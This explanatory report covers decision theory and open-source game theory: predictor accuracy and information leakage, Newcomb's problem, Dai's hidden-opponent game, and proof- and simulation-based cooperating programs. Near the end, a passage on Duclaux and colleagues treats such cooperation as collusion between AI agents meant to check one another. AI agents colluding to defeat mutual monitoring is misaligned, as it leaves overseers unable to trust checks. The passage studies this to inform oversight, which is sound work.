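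Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, limits how much uncertainty can remain after a predictor's observation. If the predictor is wrong about a two-way choice with probability e, and e is at most one half, at most h(e) bits of uncertainty remain. An evenly split choice starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, so a predictor needs an observation that carries at least 1 − h(r) bits to forecast it with accuracy r.

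| Accuracy r | Least information needed, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 |

A leak of little more than 0.03 bits can be enough to make an EDT agent cooperate with a matching predictor in the running dilemma, because r only has to exceed 0.6. In Newcomb's problem r only has to exceed 0.5005, so less than a millionth of a bit can be enough to make the agent one-box.

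These figures are minimums, and a leak of that size doesn't guarantee the accuracy. An observation that reveals the choices of 3% of players and nothing about the rest also carries 0.03 bits but gives an accuracy of only 0.515. Such an observation would have to reveal the choices of a fifth of the players, which is 0.2 bits, to raise the accuracy to 0.6.

### When the agent randomises

An agent who randomises limits a predictor's accuracy, even if the predictor knows exactly who the agent is. In an example from Neal, half the participants in Newcomb's problem take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. A predictor that can always tell the two groups apart, but can't foresee the outcome of the randomising, is right 80% of the time. Identifying a participant's group gives the predictor one bit of information about who she is, but only 0.28 bits about what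 she will do.

A participant who has decided to take only the opaque box with probability 0.8 can work out that the predictor has filled it. If her coin then comes up for taking both boxes, she knows the forecast was wrong. The predictor is still right 80% of the time, but her choice is no longer evidence about the contents of the box.

Nozick avoided this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds the rule unmotivated and compares it to withholding the million from anyone whose reasoning involved logarithms. Aaronson suggested instead that the predictor fill the box with the same probability that the participant gives to taking one box. EDT then recommends taking one box with certainty and CDT recommends taking both with certainty, but the predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half.

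What the predictor learns also depends on when the randomising happens. Alice gained nothing by learning the strategy of a robot that randomised in rock-paper-scissors. But Kovařík and colleagues point out that Bob, who sends the robot, could instead choose at random among three robots, each of which can play only one move. If Alice learns which robot he sent, she knows its move, because the randomising happened before she looked.

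### Predicting from two categories

A predictor of people can sort them into categories and use the record of how each category has chosen. Neal's simplest example has two.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all participants | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the category that takes one box | 5% | 55% |

Overall, 15% of participants take one box. The obvious rule is to predict that everyone in category 1 takes both boxes and everyone in category 2 takes one. This rule is correct for 73.3% of the people who take one box and 89.4% of those who take both.

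Neal wants the predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, so it has to randomise. It still forecasts one box for everyone in category 2, but also forecasts it for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the people in category 1. It then correctly predicts some of the one-boxers it used to miss, but misjudges some two-boxers. Its accuracy becomes 0.770 for both one-boxers and two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy these categories allow.

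| Rule | Accuracy for one-boxers | Accuracy for two-boxers | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecast two boxes | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Forecast the commoner choice in each category | 73.3% | 89.4% | 87% |
| Neal's randomised rule | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77% |

Neal's predictor has the lowest overall rate of correct predictions of the three. Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that calling a predictor highly accurate refers only to this overall rate. EDT needs the probability that the prediction is correct given each choice, which the overall rate doesn't determine, so Levi thought the problem had no determinate solution. Neal replies, convincingly, that accuracy given the choice is the natural requirement because it measures the predictor's skill.

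The two measures of leakage also give different results here. Knowing the category raises the best guesser's overall success rate only from 85% to 87%, but it removes about 0.18 of the 0.61 bits of uncertainty in a choice split 15 to 85. The randomised forecast provides about 0.12 bits, and by the data-processing inequality it cannot provide more than the category does.

Being equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers can require a predictor to forecast one box for people who are more likely to take both. In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of participants belong to a category in which 40% take one box, and nobody outside that category does. The highest accuracy the predictor can achieve for both groups is 0.941. To reach it, the predictor has to forecast one box for 94% of the people in the category, although 60% of them take both.

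Narrower categories can improve the forecasts, but they need more data. Four yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone has taken a philosophy course, give 16 categories, while 20 give more than a million. Neal estimates that counting choices in that many categories would take hundreds of millions of participants. He suggests instead using a statistical model that assumes the attributes interact only in pairs, then grouping people by their predicted probability of taking one box.

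The predictor also can't rely on asking people what they would do, because they may choose differently when the money is real. Neal's unscrupulous predictor instead tells a sample of people that they face a predictor of a certain accuracy, perhaps bribes others to pose as satisfied past participants, and records the sample's choices. If those choices aren't predictable enough to support the accuracy it claimed, it tries again with a new sample and claims a lower accuracy.

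Neal sees some evidence in Shafir and Tversky's Newcomb task that this could work. A simple rule based on earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. He warns that these figures are probably too high, because the rule was fitted to the same 40 people it was tested on.

### When the participant knows her own category

Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) describe an oracle named Cassandra who is right 99% of the time. In their story, a single parent takes one box and wins the million. Cassandra has asked a philosophy graduate student only whether she studies philosophy. The student then takes both boxes, to the approval of her classmates, and leaves with $1,000.

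Neal thinks the story is meant to mock two-boxers, but that the student chose correctly. Philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she could tell in advance that the opaque box was empty, as could the philosophers who had defended two-boxing in print.

A participant who knows her category and the predictor's rule learns nothing more about the forecast from her own choice. In the two-category example, someone in category 1 knows the opaque box has a 13.9% chance of being full, whichever choice she makes. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. The predictor's accuracy across the population is still 0.770, but that figure no longer applies to her.

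She might plausibly not know her category if the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants. Her choice is then evidence about which category she is in. Before choosing, she thinks there is a 20% chance that she is in category 2. If she finds herself taking one box, this rises to 73%, because most one-boxers are in that category. The chance that the predictor forecast her choice correctly is then exactly 0.770.

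She might also know her category but have little idea how people in it choose. Her own choice then gives her a sample of one. Neal considers a predictor that uses two categories and has an accuracy of 0.7, and assumes she starts out thinking every rate of one-boxing is equally likely in each category. When the categories are the same size, she should put the chance of a correct forecast at 0.7. When they make up 80% and 20% of participants, someone in the larger category should put it at about 0.72 and someone in the smaller at about 0.63.

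Private knowledge can have a similar effect. The predictor may not know that a participant has read Nozick or has developed a headache while deliberating. In one of Neal's cases, a fifth of participants share a trait like this. Those who have it should estimate the predictor's accuracy at about 0.56, and everyone else at about 0.73.

All these figures are well above 0.5005, so an EDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem whichever one applies. But 0.56 is below the 0.6 threshold for cooperating in the running dilemma. If two EDT agents with these beliefs faced the same matching predictor, the one with the unusual trait would defect and the other would cooperate.

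### Dai's game with hidden opponents

In the game that prompted RickJS's objection, programs know which types of player are in the game but not which one they are facing. In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai imagined that Omega has written two programs that follow TDT and that you submit a third. Omega's programs read your program's source code, and then Omega picks two of the three at random to play the running dilemma once.

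If you submit a program that follows CDT, it will defect. Each of Omega's two TDT programs, when picked, calculates that its opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT program or yours. The two TDT programs use the same reasoning, so they make the same move. If a TDT program cooperates, it gets 5 against the other TDT program and 0 against yours, or 2.5 on average. If it defects, it gets 1 against either. So it cooperates, and your program gets 6 whenever it plays.

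If you submit a TDT program instead, all three cooperate and yours gets 5. Dai concluded that you should submit the defector, even if you follow TDT yourself. He added that if you had to play in person and could rewrite your own decision procedure, you would turn yourself into a defector before the game began. He meant this to refute Yudkowsky's claim that TDT agents have no reason to rewrite themselves in problems where the payoff depends only on their decisions.

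The defector does well because its opponent doesn't know which program it is facing. Omega's programs have read all of the defector's code and predict its move perfectly, but they have to use one policy for both opponents. If they defected, they would lose the benefit of cooperating with each other. Even if defectors were more common, TDT programs would still do better by cooperating as long as the chance of meeting a defector stayed below 80%, since cooperating would be worth, on average, 5 times the chance of meeting another TDT program, and defecting would be worth 1.

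### Adding a signal of the opponent's type

Suppose each of Omega's programs receives a signal of its opponent's type, and each signal is independently correct with probability a. The programs could always cooperate, or cooperate only when the signal indicates another TDT program. Since they reason alike, they adopt the same policy.

A program that uses the signal defects against your defector with probability a and so gets a on average. Against its fellow, which also uses the signal, it gets

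5a² + 6a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² = 1 + 4a.

The first term is for mutual cooperation, the second for wrongly defecting against a fellow that cooperates, and the third for mutual defection. When the program wrongly cooperates with a fellow that defects, it gets 0. Each kind of opponent is equally likely, so using the signal is worth

(a + 1 + 4a)/2 = (1 + 5a)/2.

Always cooperating is worth 2.5, so using the signal is better only if its accuracy, a, is above 0.8. If the agent is equally likely to be either of two types, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its type, and a signal with accuracy 0.8 carries 0.28 bits of information about it.

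Once the programs use the signal, your defector gets 6 when they mistake it for one of their own and 1 when they don't. If a is the probability that they identify it correctly, its average payoff is 6(1 − a) + a = 6 − 5a.

| Accuracy of the signal | Better policy for Omega's programs | Their average payoff | Your defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always cooperate | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | Always cooperate | 2.5 | 6 |
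| 0.9 | Use the signal | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | Use the signal | 3 | 1 |

As the accuracy passes 0.8, your defector's payoff drops abruptly from 6 to 2. You would then do better to submit a TDT program, which would get 5, because Omega's programs would detect from its code that there was no defector in the game, ignore their signals and cooperate.

The threshold is high because a TDT program loses more by mistaking a fellow TDT program for a defector than it gains by recognizing a real one. When two TDT programs cooperate less with each other, each loses 4 per unit fall in their rate of cooperation, while defecting against a defector gains only 1. If the signal indicates a defector, the opponent is a fellow TDT program with probability 1 − a, so the signal is worth using only if a is more than four times 1 − a, which means above 0.8.

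### Disguises and first moves

Yudkowsky replied that Omega's programs might instead defect whenever someone submitted a CDT program. Nobody would then have a reason to submit one, since with the running payoffs it would get 1 instead of 6. But carrying out this threat would also reduce the payoff to Omega's programs from 2.5 to 1, so a submitter might doubt that they would do it.

The signal lets Omega's programs threaten a defector at less loss to themselves. If its accuracy is 0.7, using it cuts the defector's payoff to 2.5, which makes submitting a TDT program the better choice. Each of Omega's programs loses only 0.25 on average by carrying out the threat. But once the defector is in the game, they would still do slightly better by ignoring the signal, so the threat works only if the submitter believes they will use it anyway.

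Yudkowsky also compared the submitted program to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. TDT players may keep cooperating if they are unlikely enough to meet the cardboard, but its success doesn't make it more rational than they are. A piece of cardboard that always took one box would likewise do better than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. Cardboard can't respond to anything, so in a sense it moves first, but it also can't adapt to a more complicated situation.

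He then asked who had written on the cardboard. A person who submits a defector because she expects TDT players to cooperate with it is reasoning about how they will respond to her choice, while assuming that they will take her choice as given. Yudkowsky thought this assumed an answer to the question of who moves first. Vladimir Nesov made a similar objection, that the submitted source code leaves out the programmer's decision to submit it, which depended on the code of Omega's programs.

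Dai tried to close this gap by having Omega write its programs after seeing the submission, so that the programs would have no information about the programmer. Yudkowsky replied that the programs might infer her existence. Dai then explained that a TDT agent would rewrite itself as a CDT agent to look the same as players who had followed CDT from the start, so that Omega's programs couldn't treat it differently.

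Nesov answered that when an agent looks like an innocent type, others can still infer that the appearance is probably part of a plot. If many agents adopted the disguise, players who really had started out with CDT would become less credible too, so agents who hoped to exploit it would have to decide among themselves who could use it. An observer who reads the code learns what the agent is now but not how it came to be that way, and so has to go by how common such disguises are.

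Dai used the same point in his own defence. If everyone knew that Omega mostly chose players who had started with CDT, threatening to defect against rewritten agents wouldn't be very credible, because Omega's programs would usually be punishing players who had always used CDT. He admitted that he didn't know how to make this notion of credibility precise. Yudkowsky accepted that his theory lacked an account of who moves first. Dai's example therefore succeeds if the other programs must take the submitted code as given, but nobody in the thread showed whether they must.

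A further comment described a case with no programmer. A child named Bob is born into a population of TDT agents with a random mutation that makes him follow CDT. He looks like everyone else and plays many dilemmas with neighbours who don't know his type. He gets 6 each time, while his neighbours get 5 when they play each other. No threat could have prevented the mutation, and the commenter asked what would keep the number of Bobs small.

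### Players who are partly readable

David Gauthier had suggested an answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always defects in a one-shot dilemma, as Bob does. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she recognises as constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

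Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one and is exploited. Finally, let m be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. In the running dilemma, we can count gains and losses from the 1 that each player gets from mutual defection. A constrained maximiser gains 4 by cooperating with another and loses 1 when exploited, while a straightforward maximiser gains 5 by exploiting someone. Being constrained is the better disposition if

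4mp − (1 − m)q > 5mq,

which we can rewrite as

p/q > 5/4 + (1 − m)/(4m).

For any payoffs, Gauthier's condition is

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − m)(P − S)/[m(R − P)].

Successful recognition has to be more than 1.5 times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than 3.5 times as likely if only a tenth is. The first constrained maximisers in a population of defectors therefore need to be very good at recognising each other.

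Similarly, if half the population in Dai's game uses the signal and the other half are Bobs, who always defect, the users do better than the Bobs when a is above 0.6. The earlier threshold was higher, at 0.8, because it compared using the signal with always cooperating, which is the comparison TDT agents make. When Bobs are rare, TDT agents who use the signal lose more by mistaking each other for Bobs than they gain by detecting real ones. They may therefore ignore a signal that would have kept the number of Bobs down.

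Gauthier's argument is about which disposition benefits you, and critics can reply as two-boxers do. Once others have judged you to be a cooperator, you do better by defecting. It would be even better to look like a cooperator without being one, and the people who would gain most from this are the ones others are trying to detect.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed a different account of partly readable players in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013). Ordinary game theory assumes that if you switched to another strategy, the other players would carry on as before. Halpern and Pass let you believe that the others might learn of your switch and respond. They show that rational players can then cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even if everyone believes that the others are rational and would remain so after a switch. Their version of rationality rules out a strategy only if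 its best possible result is worse than the worst result of some alternative. In the running dilemma, cooperating can get you 5 and defecting can get you as little as 1, so cooperation is not ruled out.

Valerio Capraro and Halpern later worked out how large a leak cooperation requires. Suppose you think the other player will cooperate with probability b. If you decide to defect, there is a probability c that they will notice beforehand and defect too. Cooperating is worth 5b. Defecting is worth

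c + (1 − c)(1 + 5b) = 1 + 5b(1 − c),

so cooperating is better if bc is above 1/5. If you are sure the other player intends to cooperate, a 20% chance that your defection would leak is enough to make you indifferent.

This agrees with Lewis's calculation for predictors. A player who always cooperates with cooperators and detects a fifth of defectors has an accuracy of 1 for cooperators and 0.2 for defectors, which average 0.6. The similarity is limited because Halpern and Pass describe a belief about what would happen if you changed your strategy. According to the last-moment test, the other player, unlike a predictor, has partly seen your choice.

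In infinitely repeated games, leaks can make cooperation hard to avoid. Akihiko Matsui's *Information Leakage Forces Cooperation* (1989) considers two players who each choose a strategy for the whole series of games. There is a small probability that one of them then learns the other's strategy and may revise their own. Matsui proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one without threats that a player would be unwilling to carry out) then has an efficient or nearly efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

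Permanent defection fails in the running dilemma if the players care only about their long-run average payoff. One player could offer to cooperate by cooperating in the first round, then keep cooperating if the other player did too and otherwise defect forever. If this strategy doesn't leak, the other player defects, and the offer lowers the first player's payoff by 1 in a single round, which doesn't affect the long-run average. If it leaks, the other player sees that cooperating from the start would bring both of them 5 per round and revises their strategy. The offer therefore doesn't lower the first player's long-run average and may raise it a great deal.

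The effect of a leak depends on whether the game is repeated. If you play only once and your plan to cooperate leaks, a selfish opponent can exploit you. In a long series, the leaked strategy can include a promise to reward cooperation and a threat to punish defection.

### How well people predict strangers

Gauthier's condition depends partly on how well people can read each other. Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Their 99 participants, who hadn't met before, talked in groups of three for 30 minutes. They knew they would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. Afterwards, each participant chose whether to cooperate or defect with each partner and predicted what that partner would do.

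About 74% of the moves were cooperative. Participants were right 81% of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57% of the time when they predicted defection. Since only about 26% of the moves were defections, the predictions of defection were much better than chance.

About 76% of the predictions were right, but always predicting cooperation would have been right 74% of the time, so accuracy given the move is again more informative. The figures imply that participants correctly predicted about 89% of cooperative moves and 40% of defections. The average of the two, about 65%, would be enough for an EDT agent to cooperate with a matching predictor at the running payoffs. The predictions carried only about 0.07 bits of information about the moves.

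Later results are more modest. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined three new studies with Frank and colleagues' experiment and two replications, by Brosig (2002) and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012). In all six, students talked in groups of two to four for 10 to 30 minutes, knowing that a dilemma would follow. Sparks and colleagues measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that someone predicts cooperation when the partner cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it when the partner defects. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance.

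| Study | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Brosig's data, reanalysed | 143 | 2.58 |
| First new study | 60 | 0.90 |
| Second new study | 84 | 2.19 |
| Third new study | 158 | 4.00 |
| All six studies combined | | 2.19 |

The first new study, which had the largest groups, found no sign that people could predict each other. Sparks and colleagues suggest that prediction may be harder when conversation is spread across more people. Results varied widely between studies, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined ratio runs from 1.34 to 3.57. People seem to predict strangers better than chance, but it is hard to say by how much.

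An odds ratio doesn't depend directly on how common cooperation is, so we can convert it into an accuracy. If people identify cooperators and defectors with the same accuracy r, the odds ratio is [r/(1 − r)]². A ratio of 2.19 then gives an accuracy of just under 0.6, with a range from about 0.54 to 0.65. For the same ratio, the average accuracy is lower if the two accuracies differ. It was probably somewhat lower here, because Sparks and colleagues found that people predicted cooperation too often.

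This puts a typical stranger close to the threshold for the running dilemma, but the participants played for payoffs less favourable to cooperation. In Frank and colleagues' experiment, T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so an EDT agent facing a matching predictor would have cooperated only if the predictor's accuracy was above 0.75. In the second and third new studies, where the payoffs were 4, 2.25, 1.5 and 0, the threshold was about 0.84. None of the estimates suggests that strangers predict each other that well after a short conversation.

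The combined figure may understate what people can learn when they speak openly, because Sparks and colleagues left out players who announced that they would defect, and these players' partners always predicted them correctly. Some participants in the new studies already knew each other, which could have raised the figure, but leaving out the acquainted pairs that the researchers could identify made little difference.

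When people don't know that a dilemma is coming, the evidence is weaker. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected During Small Talk With Strangers*, had groups of three students of the same sex talk to each other and only afterwards told them about the game. The students couldn't reliably predict how the others would play. Two other groups watched the conversations on video. Only the viewers who didn't know about the game came close to beating chance overall, and they reliably beat it only for speakers of the opposite sex. Crossed arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face didn't predict defection, although earlier research had proposed them as signs of a defector.

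DeSteno and colleagues (2012) found that strangers who talked face to face predicted each other's play better than strangers who used a web chat, although the game was also unannounced. Players could cooperate to different degrees in that game, so the two studies don't conflict directly. Perhaps people reveal more when they have a particular choice in mind, even though those who plan to defect then have a reason to hide it. In the announced games, people could also discuss their moves and make promises, so the successful predictors may have learned more from what their partners said about the game than from their partners' general character.

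## When each player can predict the other

Suppose both prisoners are programs, and each can predict the other by reading its source code before moving. Each programmer wants their program to cooperate only with programs that cooperate. The obvious way to do this is to have the program run its opponent's code and copy the resulting move.

```
Copier(opponent):
    move = run opponent against Copier
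    return move
```

Copier cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Against a second Copier, it never finishes. The first Copier has to run the second to get its move, but the second begins by running the first, which begins by running the second again, and so on without end.

A time limit stops this regress but doesn't give the right answer. Suppose each Copier stops simulating after a million steps. Simulating a program takes at least as many steps as running it, so the real Copier reaches its limit before the simulated one does. Both programs then play the fallback move their programmers chose. If the fallback is defection, two Copiers defect against each other. If it is cooperation, anyone can exploit them with a program that runs for a million steps and then defects.

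We could instead look for pairs of moves that are consistent with both programs, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) proposed in *Program equilibrium*. But when two Copiers play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent. When a Copier plays a program that does the opposite of its opponent, no pair of moves is consistent. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that a method that can find several answers or none doesn't determine a program's move.

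### Comparing source code

McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each found a program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, that avoids the regress by never running its opponent.

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to CliqueBot's code:
        return cooperate
    return defect
```

The definition isn't circular, because a program can refer to its own complete source code using a standard programming trick. In the running dilemma, two CliqueBots get 5 each. A CliqueBot defects against any other program, so if you submit something else against it, you get at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs alone, which makes the pair what Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium in 2004.

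Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can give the players any payoffs they could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the other could hold them down to. In the running dilemma, that minimum is 1. Some of these equilibria are therefore unfair. For example, you might always cooperate while the other player cooperates half the time, which gives you 2.5 and the other player 5.5. If each program defects unless the other contains exactly the agreed code, neither player can gain by deviating.

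CliqueBot needs only the text of the opponent's program, but it defects if that text differs at all from its own. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld noted that an extra space would break the equilibrium. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Players can agree on a text if they talk beforehand, but programmers working separately are unlikely to write the same one.

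Looser comparisons of text can be exploited. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in an opponent's code. He thought the winning program had contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied programs that look for a proof of what the opponent will do. Their simplest is FairBot.

```
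FairBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent cooperates with FairBot
    if there is one:
        return cooperate
    return defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can describe programs and proofs. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which looks like the regress again. They cooperate because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, for any statement S, if a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. We can derive this in five steps.

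1. Construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true". Arithmetic allows this kind of self-reference, much as a program can refer to its own code.
2. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. L and the fact that L is provable together imply S, so S is provable too.
3. We assumed that the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". Combining this with step 2, it can prove "if L is provable, then S is true".
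4. But that sentence is L, so the system has proved L.
5. The system can now confirm that L is provable, and S follows from step 3.

Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of S, so anyone who reads its code can prove that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable, so FairBot's search finds the proof and both programs cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation.

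The two programs don't have to be identical. Suppose two FairBots are written in different programming languages, and let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". A proof of S would yield a proof that each cooperates, which would make the other cooperate, so the theorem applies as before. Barasz and colleagues show that even FairBots with different axioms can cooperate if the axioms have enough in common.

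The same argument doesn't show that two FairBots defect against each other, even though mutual defection also seemed consistent. FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof that the other player cooperates, not when it finds a proof that the other defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) described a program that does the latter, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. Each defects if it finds a proof that the other defects, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

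Critch, Dennis and Russell's version of FairBot is DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two DupocBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. CupodBot does the reverse and cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, using a transposition argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so it would also turn a proof that CupodBot cooperates into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. But if DupocBot found the first proof, it would cooperate, making the second proof false. So neither program finds a proof, and each falls back on its default. DupocBot defects and gets 6, while CupodBot cooperates and gets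 0.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, so it gets 5 against them when it could have got 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by checking how its opponent plays against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
       and a proof that opponent defects against DefectBot:
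        return cooperate
    return defect
```

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against unconditional cooperators. When it searches for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, it has to use axioms slightly stronger than Peano arithmetic. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so the proof depends on Peano arithmetic being consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom for this search.

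A proof-based program needs its opponent's exact code and enough time to search. Extra spaces in the code don't affect it, but proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible in practice. A proof-based program can also miss chances to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of increasingly slow-moving FairBots and state that any program of PrudentBot's general type that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with some of them. No program is best against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

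Duclaux and colleagues also relax the assumption that programs see each other's exact code. In their model, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. If this distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, the players face the ordinary dilemma. In their experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in an evolutionary model, where successful programs become more common. They see this as a reason to control what AI agents know about one another, because cooperation in their examples represents collusion between agents meant to check each other.

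### Simulating with a chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to repair Copier without any proofs. His program sometimes cooperates without looking at its opponent.

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        return the result of running opponent against GroundedFairBot
```

When two of these programs meet, each level of the simulation stops with probability ε. If ε is 0.01, the chain averages 100 levels, counting the real program. The last level cooperates, the level above copies it, and so on up to the real program. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated dilemmas that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

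Suppose your program cooperates with GroundedFairBot with probability p and can't tell a simulation from the real game. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and your expected payoff in the running dilemma is

5[ε + (1 − ε)p] + (1 − p).

Your expected payoff rises with p if ε is below 0.8. When ε is 0.01, always cooperating gets you 5 and always defecting gets you 1.05. This limit on ε is the same condition as for the agents who watched a joint simulation, whose cooperation was stable if each further simulation had more than a 20% chance of running.

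GroundedFairBot only has to run its opponent's code, so it works even if nobody can interpret that code. Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that it also cooperates with FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, GroundedFairBot certainly does too, whether or not it simulates FairBot. A proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would make GroundedFairBot cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

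*A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions the drawback that the simulations can take a long time. GroundedFairBot also may never finish if its opponent doesn't finish, and it cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as FairBot does.

| Program | What it has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Read the opponent's text | Any difference in the text leads to defection |
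| FairBot | Prove what the opponent does | It can't find a proof |
| GroundedFairBot | Run the opponent | The run takes too long, or the opponent detects the simulation |

### More players and repeated samples

GroundedFairBot's method breaks down when there are more than two players. If each program has to simulate two others unless it stops, new simulations can start faster than existing ones finish. If ε is 0.1, the probability that they all finish is only 1/9.

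Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by having each program use random numbers to determine its position in an imaginary repeated game. If it is in the first round, it moves at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the players in every earlier round and responds to what they did. It puts the simulated programs in those rounds by choosing which random numbers they receive. Each simulation is therefore in an earlier round than the program running it, and the process has to end. (The programs also have to store and reuse results, because otherwise the expected running time can be infinite even though they are certain to finish.)

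If all the programs read the same list of random numbers, they can achieve nearly every outcome possible with Tennenholtz's comparison of texts, plus some coordinated outcomes. They can't always do so if each has its own private list. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. If pirate 1 defects, she can get 14, but the others can limit her to 9 if both hire a lawyer.

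Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, depending on a private random number. Each of the other programs simulates hers with its own random numbers, so its simulation shows her defecting at most three quarters of the time. But the simulations don't necessarily show her defecting when she really does, or agree with each other. She averages at least 10.75 if the others respond by hiring lawyers, and at least 10.66 if they respond by defecting. She gets only 10 by cooperating, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that relies only on simulation can fix this without shared random numbers, provided that programs can't punish an opponent by not finishing.

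Taking several samples of an opponent's behaviour can help in other games. In another of their examples, one player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player. Sending it doubles it to $6. The second player then either returns $4 and keeps $2, or keeps everything. Suppose his program is greedy with probability q, and the sender's program simulates it once and sends the money if the simulation is fair. He expects

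(1 − q)(2 + 4q),

which is highest at 2.25, when he is greedy a quarter of the time. If the sender instead simulates him twice and requires both results to be fair, he expects

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q),

which is highest when q is 0. A second look is therefore enough to make honesty his best policy, even though neither look reveals what he will actually do.

Researchers don't yet know exactly which outcomes simulation can support with private randomness, and they lack a formal definition of the robustness they want. Oesterheld told Filan that harmless changes to a program clearly shouldn't destroy cooperation, but that it is harder to say which changes are harmless. For example, it isn't clear how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time instead of always.

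### When the agent can simulate its predictor

An agent can also lose by learning too much about the other player. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, usually called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor.

Suppose the agent can simulate the predictor, but the predictor can't simulate the agent and has only a general model of how it reasons. The agent runs its simulation and learns whether the opaque box is full. It then treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes, since that pays $1,000 more either way. The predictor can work this out without following every step of the agent's reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't work out the prediction might have taken only the opaque box and received $1 million.

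By predicting the predictor, the agent learns what the boxes contain, as if they were transparent. It would have the same difficulty against a matching predictor in the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report, where it would get 1 instead of 5.

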